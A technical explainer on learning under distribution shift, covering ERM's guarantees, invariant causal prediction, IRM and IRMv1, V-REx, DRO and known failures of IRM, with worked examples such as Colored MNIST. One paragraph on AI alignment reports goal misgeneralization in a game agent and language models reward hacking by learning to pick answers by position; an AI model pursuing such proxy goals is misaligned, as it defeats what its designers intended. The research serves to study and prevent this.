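# Invariant, distributionally robust and causal learning under distribution shift, and how they compare with ordinary training

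## Spurious features, environments and what ordinary training guarantees

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine learning model's training data and the data it is later applied to. Ordinary training selects the model with the lowest average error on the training data. A model with very low training error can still fail after a shift because it relies on features that went with the right answer in training but no longer do. Invariant learning, distributionally robust optimization and causal representation learning are three families of proposed remedies. All three aim for models that rely on relationships that stay stable when conditions change.

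*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the standard example, in which someone trains a neural network on labelled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it minimized its training error with a shortcut, classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The background is a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label (the answer the model should predict) changes from one set of conditions to another.

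This thought experiment has a real counterpart. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Because a few pictures are weak evidence, the paper also measured the effect with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained on images from ten cameras in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new images from those same locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the region. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more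 than twice as high at the other locations. Background clutter therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) describes how models that combine images and text may infer an object from its usual background when the object is absent. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that such models do not train on the labels of one narrow task, so the misleading association comes from their broad pre-training data.

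### Empirical risk minimization and its guarantee

Ordinary training is formally called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* assumes that inputs x are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution P(x), and that a "supervisor" labels each input with y according to P(y|x), which is also fixed and unknown. The goal is to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss over the joint distribution. Because that distribution is unknown, the risk can't be computed, so ERM minimizes the average loss over the training examples instead.

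When is the substitution safe? Vapnik's condition is uniform convergence: as the examples accumulate, the training error must approach the true error for all candidate functions at once, including the worst-behaved one. For classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, this leads to a bound. With probability at least 1 − η, every candidate satisfies

true error < training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n )

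where n is the number of examples and h, the VC-dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidates is. Linear rules on ten input variables have h = 11. With η at 0.05, the extra term is about 0.10 for ten thousand examples and about 0.012 for a million.

More data thus tightens the guarantee, but only for one distribution, because the training error and the true error both refer to the same P. The cow classifier satisfies the bound. If future photographs show cows on grass as often as the old ones did, it will do about as well as it did in training. A million more pictures from the same source would make that more certain, but would not help the classifier recognize the cow on the beach.

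Training might settle on the background even when the animal's shape would serve equally well. Large neural networks often have at least as many parameters as training examples, and many different parameter settings fit the data perfectly. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training then tends towards the simplest of these solutions, and a large green texture is easier to detect than a cow.

### Environments and out-of-distribution risk

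To do better, a method needs some information about what changes. This information usually comes from dividing the data into environments, also called domains, each collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or with one camera. Standard practice discards this information by shuffling the data. For example, the original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST was made by shuffling them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that data are not shuffled this way in nature.

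Domain generalization is the task of training on several labelled environments in order to predict well in another one that provides no training data. It is harder than domain adaptation, where unlabelled inputs from the test environment are available during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that without data from the test environment, a method has to assume that something stays the same between training and test. The proposed methods differ mainly in what they assume stays the same.

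Arjovsky and colleagues measure success by the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk. Write R^e(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f in environment e. Then

R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over all environments e in E_all

where E_all contains the training environments and also every other environment in which the predictor should work, observed or hypothetical. The maximum makes this a demanding standard, since one bad environment spoils the score however rare it is. A milder alternative treats environments as random draws and asks for low error on average over them; Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, take that route. Either way, someone has to say which environments count. If E_all allowed the labels to change arbitrarily, no predictor could do well.

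### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

A joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), so a shift can change the distribution of the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The images look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same. The classifier may fail on cartoons simply because training never constrained its predictions on them.

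P(Y|X) itself can change between environments, as when two annotators read the same sentence and only one marks it offensive. Zhu and colleagues use this case to show that if the best label depends on the annotator, a shared classifier that sees only the sentence will be less accurate than one that also has information about the annotator. They contrast this with the usual image benchmarks, where one classifier can suit every environment. Tabular data about people or places is less favourable to a single classifier than images are, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), because variables missing from the table often change the relation between the columns and the outcome.

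The cow example can look like either kind of shift, depending on what X is. If X is the whole photograph, the right label is "cow" on both grass and sand, and only the mix of photographs changes. But the probability of a cow given only the background colour differs from place to place. A network that uses only the background therefore turns a harmless change in the inputs into a change in the relation it depends on.

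### Why causes are candidates for stability

Which relations should stay put? Much of this field takes its answer from causality, and the formal tool is the structural equation model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable's direct causes and some random noise produce it. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with three variables:

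- X1 ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X1 + noise with variance σ²
- X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause, X1, and its effect, X2. Suppose two training environments of equal size have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression on the pooled data puts a weight of about 0.06 on X1 and 0.94 on X2, because X2 is nearly a copy of Y. Its mean squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for a regression on X1 alone, so ERM will select the regression that uses both variables.

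If we now intervene on X2 and fix it at one million, the pooled regression predicts a Y of roughly 940,000 every time. The prediction from X1 is exactly as good as before, because the intervention leaves the equation for Y unchanged. If E_all includes all such changes to X2 and to X1, any nonzero weight on X2 lets the error grow without limit, and so does any weight on X1 other than 1. The rule "predict Y by X1" is therefore the only weighted sum of the two variables with a finite OOD risk. However, it is much less accurate in training, which matters when the shifts are mild. The training data do contain faint evidence in favor of this rule. When fitted separately in each environment, the regression on both variables gives X2 a weight of 0.91 in one and 0.95 in the other, while the regression on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 in both.

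Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general principle that the distribution of a target variable, given all of its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on any other variables. This can fail if a direct cause is left out or if an intervention acts on the target itself. Researchers do not need to know which variables were intervened on, so they can use ordinary differences between hospitals or countries in place of deliberate experiments.

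*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The relation used to predict altitude from temperature, however, depends on how many high stations each country has.

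The causal direction between X and Y is not always obvious. In a handwritten digit, the pixels are an effect of the number the writer had in mind, which suggests that P(Y|X) may drift. But the label can also be seen as an annotator's response to the pixels, in which case the pixels are the cause and the relation is stable as long as annotators agree. Arjovsky and colleagues present this disagreement as a conversation between two students, who conclude that ERM has a good chance of success when the task is to imitate consistent human labelling. This reasoning is harder to apply to an X-ray paired with a biopsy result, because the image did not produce the result.

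### What each family assumes

Invariant learning assumes that some relation between features and label holds in every environment, including future ones, and that the training environments differ enough to reveal which relations don't. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures, and 90% in another's. The link between green backgrounds and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a reason to discard it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the best-known method of this family, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Two random halves of one dataset would be useless as environments because both follow the same distribution.

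Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes that the designer can specify a set of distributions that includes the one the model will be used on. Training then minimizes the worst expected loss over that set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey ways to define the set, such as all distributions with a given mean and variance, or all those within some distance of the training data. When that distance is zero, DRO reduces to ERM. A very wide set includes implausible distributions and can make the solution too cautious to be useful. DRO doesn't require a causal model, but its guarantee covers only distributions in the set. In the example with three variables, DRO over mixtures of the two training environments would still leave more than 0.9 of the weight on X2.

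Pixels do not cause one another, so a causal model of images needs other variables. Causal representation learning assumes that a smaller number of causal variables, such as objects and their positions, generated the raw data, and that a learner can recover them. Even when the variables are known, it can be hard to tell how they cause one another. For example, the number of storks predicts human birth rates across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that all three explanations can produce the same observed distribution. Choosing between them requires further assumptions or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions. With images, the learner must also recover the variables from the pixels.

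### The connection to AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, follow this research because a system can acquire its goal from a feature that merely accompanied the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training data was always "A", and the models learned to choose answers by position, although every training example was factually correct.

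## How invariant risk minimization works

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding the causes of a target variable. Both methods compare environments and keep the relations that don't change. Invariant causal prediction chooses among variables that have already been measured, such as gene activity. IRM starts from raw data such as pixels, so it also has to construct features that have a stable relation to the target.

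### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues begin with a target Y and a list of candidate predictors. They regress Y on each subset of the candidates and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the prediction errors) are the same in every environment. They reject the subsets that fail and report as causes only the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

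A variant of the earlier three-variable example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows how this works. Let the noise in Y have variance 10 and the noise in X2 variance 1 in both environments. Only the variance of X1 differs, at 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. There are four subsets to test:

- The empty set fails, because Y has variance 20 in one environment and 30 in the other.
- X2 alone fails if there are enough data, because its coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.968 in the other.
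- X1 alone passes, with a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 10 in both.
- X1 and X2 together also pass, with weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in both.

X1 is the only variable in both remaining subsets, so it is the only reported cause. The pair remains even though X2 is an effect of Y, because no environment has changed the relation between Y and X2. Only an environment that changes that relation or the noise in Y could rule the pair out. A relation can therefore be stable across the training environments and still change later.

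If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the method reports no false causes with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, no variable outside it can belong to every set that passes. Reporting nothing also satisfies the guarantee, and is the right result when there is only one environment. The method can find every cause only if the environments differ in enough ways. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, for instance, it is enough to intervene separately on each variable other than Y, provided that each intervention shifts that variable's mean or changes its noise.

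In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some systems. Because of this caution, however, it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Ten candidates have 1,024 subsets, and each additional candidate doubles that number. When Peters and colleagues analysed data on 6,170 yeast genes, they narrowed the list to ten candidates for each target gene, then tried subsets of at most three. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists, even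 with two environments, so no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the method would have to search about 10^236 subsets of pixels. Even with unlimited computing power, it would not suit images, because no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to an object such as a cow. The pixel at a given position may show the cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that a method for images must first recover variables closer to the objects in the photograph.

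### The price of an invariant rule

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a version of the three-variable example in which X1 and the noise in Y both have variance s, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction fails on this version, even though it involves no pixels. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a stable coefficient, but the residual variance doubles from the first environment to the second, so the test rejects X1, the true cause. With enough data, it rejects every other subset of variables too, and the method reports no causes. With only a couple of hundred observations per environment, the method could do worse and name X2 as the cause, because the regressions that include X2 differ so little between the environments that they may pass the test.

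ERM, as shown earlier, also relies on X2, with pooled weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. If the noise in X2 has variance v, the mean squared error of this predictor is

(s + 225v) / 256

In the training environment with s = 10 and v = 1, ERM's error is about 0.92. The causal rule, which uses X1 as its prediction of Y, has an error of 10. If v rises to 100 in a new environment, ERM's error rises to about 88, while the causal rule's stays at 10.

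The two rules have equal error when v is about 11, and ERM has the lower error for any smaller disturbance. The causal rule protects against larger disturbances, but in this example its training error is 11 times ERM's in one environment and 21 times in the other. A method meant to find the causal rule therefore needs an objective other than the pooled error.

### The IRM objective

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for this last step even when the task is regression.) The learner then has to solve the following problem:

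minimize Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments e

subject to: w has the lowest R^e(w∘Φ) of all classifiers, in every training environment e

R^e is the expected loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. In the example, the constraint allows Φ to keep X1 alone but not both X1 and X2, because the best weights for the pair differ between the two environments.

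For the squared error and the cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best classifier predicts the average of Y given the features. The constraint therefore requires that, for each feature value, this average be the same in every environment where that value occurs. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, restates the constraint in *Against All Likelihood* as conditional independence. For the cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, Y must be independent of the environment given Φ(X), so once we know the features, learning which hospital or camera the example came from should not change our prediction.

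With the squared error, IRM requires only the average to match. The amount of noise around it may differ, so IRM accepts X1 in the example, but invariant causal prediction does not.

The constraint alone isn't sufficient. If Y has the same average in every environment, a representation that maps every input to zero satisfies the constraint but is useless for prediction. The objective excludes such solutions because they have high error.

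### From the ideal problem to IRMv1

This is a bilevel problem because checking whether a candidate Φ satisfies the constraints requires solving another optimization problem for each environment. Repeating those checks is impractical for a neural network whose features change at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the bilevel problem with an ordinary loss function, IRMv1, in four steps.

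They first turn the constraints into a penalty:

Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much D counts relative to the error. With λ = 0, only the error term remains, and the method reduces to ERM with the environments weighted equally.

The squared distance between w and the best classifier for environment e is a poor choice for D, because minimizing it can move the representation away from invariance. Take the representation (X1, c·X2), where c controls how much of X2 is included, and let w use only the first feature. At c = 0 the representation is invariant and the distance is zero. At c = 0.01 the best classifier has to multiply the second feature by a very large number to use it, and for s = 10 the squared distance is more than 8,000. The distance then falls as c grows, so gradient descent would push the representation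 to include more of X2.

The remedy is to measure how badly w violates the normal equations, the linear equations that a least-squares solution must satisfy, which avoids dividing by small numbers. In the example, the new penalty is c²s², a smooth, bowl-shaped function of c with its minimum at c = 0.

Training could still drive the penalty toward zero without changing the model's predictions, by repeatedly halving all the features and doubling w. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by holding w fixed. In principle, this doesn't restrict the predictions the model can make, because Φ can do whatever w would have done.

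Finally, they show that in the linear case the fixed classifier can be the single number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy that multiplies it. For a linear predictor with weights v, they prove that some representation makes v an invariant predictor exactly when v is orthogonal to the gradient of the error in every environment. That is the same as the derivative with respect to w being zero at w = 1. The result is IRMv1:

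minimize Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

If the gradient is positive in some environment, scaling all the predictions down slightly would reduce the error there, and if it is negative, scaling them up slightly would. An invariant predictor should need neither correction in any environment.

For the squared error, the derivative at w = 1 is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]). The causal rule has Φ = X1, and both expectations equal s, so the derivative is zero in both environments. For the ERM predictor, the derivative is 15(15 − s)/128, which is about +0.59 at s = 10 and −0.59 at s = 20. The ERM predictor gives X2 slightly too much weight in one environment and too little in the other. On the pooled data these two gradients cancel, so ERM's overall gradient is zero. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, so they can't cancel.

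The only linear predictors in this example with a penalty of exactly zero are the causal rule and the useless rule that always predicts zero. Their summed errors are 30 and 60 respectively, so a large enough λ leads to the causal rule. But λ has to be very large, because the ERM predictor's total penalty is only 0.69 and its summed error is 28 lower than the causal rule's. Even with λ = 10,000, the solution with the lowest IRMv1 loss puts a weight of about 0.1 on X2. That weight is harmless if the noise in X2 has variance 100, but if someone sets X2 to one million, the prediction is off by more than 100,000.

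The penalized problem isn't convex even for linear predictors, so the result can depend on where training starts. Another difficulty is that neural networks train on small random batches of data, and squaring the noisy gradient from one batch would overstate the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two independent batches from the same environment, which gives the right value on average.

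### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset with a known spurious feature, color. They labeled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so no rule based on the digit's shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green to match its final label, except in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

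Color alone thus predicts the label with an accuracy of 80% and 90% in training, but only 10% in the test. These were the results, as averages over ten runs for the trained models:

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
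| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM mostly learned the color. Color is a better guide than shape whenever the two disagree, so the best possible rule for fresh data from the training environments is to follow color alone, which is right 85% of the time on average. ERM's training accuracy was about two points higher, presumably because the model memorized some labels.

IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ordinary training's in the training environments and almost 50 points higher in the test. The IRM model still used color to some extent. Its accuracy fell by about four points from training to test, whereas a model that used only shape would do equally well in both, as the grayscale model nearly does. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the IRM model's outputs were least invariant at the extremes, where there were few examples for estimating the difference between environments.

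The experiment shows that a gradient penalty can keep a neural network from relying mainly on a spurious feature, as it otherwise would. But the design favors IRM because there is only one spurious feature, and its correlation with the label varies in strength between the training environments and reverses in the test environment. The published scores also relied on hyperparameters that suited the test environment, and later comparisons that tuned hyperparameters without test data found little or no advantage over ERM.

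Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planting shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one set-up, they inserted a token that agreed with the label in 70% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none of the test examples. They kept a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, frozen and trained only a linear layer on top of it. On the book reviews with this shortcut, ERM's accuracy fell from 81.4% on data like the training data to 11.7% in the test, while IRMv1's fell from 75.8% to 67.2%. Across three datasets and three ways of producing the shortcut, IRMv1 was always more accurate than ERM in the test, by 7 to 58 points, and always less accurate on data like the training data, by 2 to 12 points.

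Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments. Even a small difference often helped, and larger ones generally helped more. If the shortcut is equally strong in both environments, IRMv1 has no difference to detect and reduces to ERM.

The benefit was much smaller when the shortcut carried some meaning of its own. One experiment used film reviews with actors' names added, so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With λ = 10, IRMv1 raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, the names had much less influence, but accuracy fell to 70.4%.

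In all of these experiments, the researchers built the environments so that the shortcut varied between them. The shortcut may not vary between natural divisions of a dataset. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but helped more when researchers built environments with different amounts of a known bias.

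### V-REx and other variants

IRMv1 is one of several ways to penalize differences between environments. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler one. Their method, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the environments' errors:

minimize Σ R^e(f) + β · Var(R^1(f), …, R^m(f))

where m is the number of training environments. With β = 0 this is again ERM, and a very large β forces the errors to be equal. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on color is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, whereas a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. Equalizing the errors therefore removes color, even though it makes the model worse in both environments. V-REx reached 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the test, slightly above IRM, with the same hyperparameters.

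Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors can also identify causes. In a linear system, a predictor recovers the true causal coefficients if its error stays the same when an experimenter sets each input variable to three different values. This works because a wrong predictor's error is a quadratic function of the value the experimenter chooses, and a quadratic can't take the same value at three different points.

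This reasoning fails if some environments are noisier than others. In the example with s = 10 and s = 20, the causal rule has errors of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. The ERM predictor's errors are 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of about 0.0004. The ERM predictor is better on both terms of the V-REx objective, so no choice of β makes the causal rule score better. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx performs poorly on such tasks and that IRM does better. But V-REx did better than IRM in versions of Colored MNIST where the mix of digits or shades also changed between environments. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) modifies the penalty slightly to give it a firmer theoretical basis.

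In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) replace the penalty with a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the average of the classifiers makes the prediction. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to reduce the prediction error in its own environment. They prove that the equilibria of this game, where changing any one classifier alone would not reduce the error in its environment, are exactly the invariant predictors, for many nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones.

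Gradient matching trains a model so that data from different environments would move its parameters in similar directions. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward a large inner product between the environments' gradients, so that a step that reduces the error in one environment tends to reduce it in the others. On a small linear problem, ERM had an accuracy of 97% in training and 57% in the test, while gradient matching had 93% in both. Optimizing the inner product directly requires second derivatives, so they approximate it with an algorithm called Fish, which updates a copy of the model on each environment in turn and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. However, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that the angles between Fish's gradient and those of the individual environments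 fluctuated considerably on two image datasets. *Fishr* (2021) matches the variance of the gradients of individual examples instead of their average direction.

### The guarantee for linear models

The experiments don't show when invariance in a few training environments implies invariance everywhere, but Arjovsky and colleagues answer this question for linear models. They assume that Y is a linear function of hidden causal variables plus mean-zero noise that is independent of those variables. The learner observes only a linear mixture of the causal variables and other, possibly spurious, ones. They also assume that a linear function of this mixture can recover the causal variables. They don't require the data to be Gaussian, or anyone to know the causal graph or the type of intervention that produced each environment.

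Let the representation be a d × d matrix of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent directions of the input. The theorem then requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position". Roughly, this means that the environments' statistics must differ in enough independent ways, so that each new environment rules out some further candidates. Under these conditions, a representation that gives an invariant predictor in the training environments gives one in all environments.

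For d = 100, a representation of rank 1 needs more than 199 environments and one of rank 50 needs more than 52. A representation that keeps more information needs fewer environments, but unless its rank is close to d, the number still grows in proportion to d. Few real datasets have that many labelled environments. The theorem also concerns exact invariance, which training with a finite λ and finite data only approximates.

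Arjovsky and colleagues tested the linear case in simulations with ten causal variables, ten variables that were effects of Y, and three training environments. In some versions they added hidden common causes or mixed the variables together. IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the variables, including true causes.

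The theorem doesn't cover Colored MNIST because the model there is a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would also remove one degree of freedom in the nonlinear case, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant predictor. But they could neither formulate a suitable nonlinear version of general position nor prove that it usually holds. Two environments were often enough in their experiments. They conjecture that in such problems only a representation that extracts the causal feature can make the two environments agree, and they leave the proof to future work.

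## Why invariant risk minimization loses its guarantee

Within two years of IRM's publication, other researchers had shown several ways it can fail to find the invariant predictor. In linear problems, it can rely on spurious features if there are too few environments. In nonlinear problems, a predictor can appear invariant in the training environments and still behave like ERM in any environment that differs enough from those. IRMv1 can also fail where exact IRM succeeds, because its penalty can be zero for predictors that aren't invariant.

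### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study classification in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Two groups of hidden features depend on it:

- d_c invariant features, which follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment
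- d_e spurious features, which follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment e

The learner sees only x = f(z_c, z_e), a mixture of the two groups that loses no information. It has unlimited data from each of E environments, so sampling error can't explain any failure.

If f is linear and E > d_e, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. If instead E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that satisfies the constraint uses spurious features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM picks the predictor with the lowest error among those that satisfy the constraint, so it relies on spurious features.

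A small example shows how spurious features can satisfy the constraint. Suppose the two labels are equally common. One invariant feature has mean y, and there are two spurious features, A and B. All three have variance 1. In one training environment A has mean 2y and B has mean 0, and in the other these means are swapped. Neither A nor B alone has a stable relation to the label, but (A + B)/√2 has mean 1.41y and variance 1 in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal for it in both. It predicts the label with 92% accuracy, compared with 84% for the invariant feature.

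IRM therefore uses both and reaches 96% accuracy. ERM restricted to linear rules finds the same rule, so the constraint has no effect here. In a new environment where A has mean −2y and B has mean 0, the rule's accuracy falls to 28%. A third training environment in which both A and B have mean 2y would have prevented this, because the mean of the combination would be twice as large there as in the other two.

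Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, if the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor using only those features can satisfy the constraint and still perform better in training than the best invariant predictor. In their toy calculations, this remained possible until there were roughly d_e − d_c environments.

The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues gave only a sufficient number of environments. With 10 invariant features, 90 spurious ones and no other input dimensions, it requires more than 100 environments, while the new threshold is 90. The new result also shows that the threshold is necessary, because IRM fails below it. The threshold depends on the number of hidden spurious features rather than the number of pixels, which makes it easier to meet, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious features than environments.

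### Nonlinear features

For a nonlinear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. The construction uses the fact that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian concentrate near a sphere. With d_e spurious features of variance 1, nearly all examples lie about √d_e from their mean, so a ball with a slightly larger radius, √(ε·d_e) with ε just above 1, contains nearly all of them.

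Draw such a ball around the mean for each label in each training environment. If an example's spurious features fall inside any ball, the predictor ignores them and does what the best invariant predictor would do. If they fall outside every ball, it uses all the features, as ERM would. For ε between 1 and 2, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e(ε − 1)²/8)

With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 in 100 trillion.

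IRMv1's penalty is the square of a gradient averaged over the training data. Examples outside the balls are so rare that they hardly affect the average, and the penalty shrinks in proportion to p², apart from a factor that grows only linearly with d_e. The predictor also has a slightly lower error than the invariant one on those rare examples, so the IRMv1 objective can favor it. A realistic training set would probably contain no examples outside the balls, and the two predictors would then be indistinguishable.

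In a new environment whose means are far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls. With ten training environments and ε = 1.5, a distance about 4.2 times that between a typical example and its own mean is enough for the predictor to agree with ERM on more than 99.9% of examples. If the correlations between the spurious features and the label are also reversed strongly enough, the theorem implies that the predictor's error is above 97%.

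This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. To reach that solution, a network would have to change its rule just beyond the edge of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them. Colored MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because both colors occur with every digit in every environment.

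Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works in the nonlinear case only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and that ERM or DRO should then do just as well. They don't prove the claim about ERM and DRO, and Colored MNIST is evidence that it doesn't always hold. Its training data cover every combination of digit and color, yet ERM still learns mainly the color.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

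Neither result depends on the shortcut that makes IRMv1 practical. IRMv1 tests only whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues use a version of Colored MNIST with two bits in place of an image to show that this test is too weak. Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 stands for the digit's shape and differs from Y with probability α. X2 stands for the color and differs from Y with probability β, which varies between environments.

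They set α to 0.1 and train on two environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. In the test environment β is 0.9, so the color usually points to the wrong label. All the learned predictors are weighted sums of the two bits. The loss is half the squared error, and "linear IRM" is the version that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight λ goes to infinity:

| Method | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Test loss, β = 0.9 |
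|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM puts more weight on the color than ERM does. The algebra is short enough to show why. Call the weights a and b, and let c = 1 − 2β be the correlation between color and label. The penalty is zero in an environment when the average squared prediction equals the average product of prediction and label:

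a² + b² + 1.6abc = 0.8a + bc

For this to hold at two different values of c, the terms that contain c must match, and so must the terms that don't. That gives 1.6ab = b and a² + b² = 0.8a. If b = 0, then a is either 0.8 (the invariant predictor) or 0 (the useless one). Otherwise, a = 0.625 and b = ±0.33. These last two predictors use the color, but their penalty is zero for every value of c, so more environments of this kind can't rule them out. When the average β in training is below about 0.29, the one with positive b has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so linear IRM selects it.

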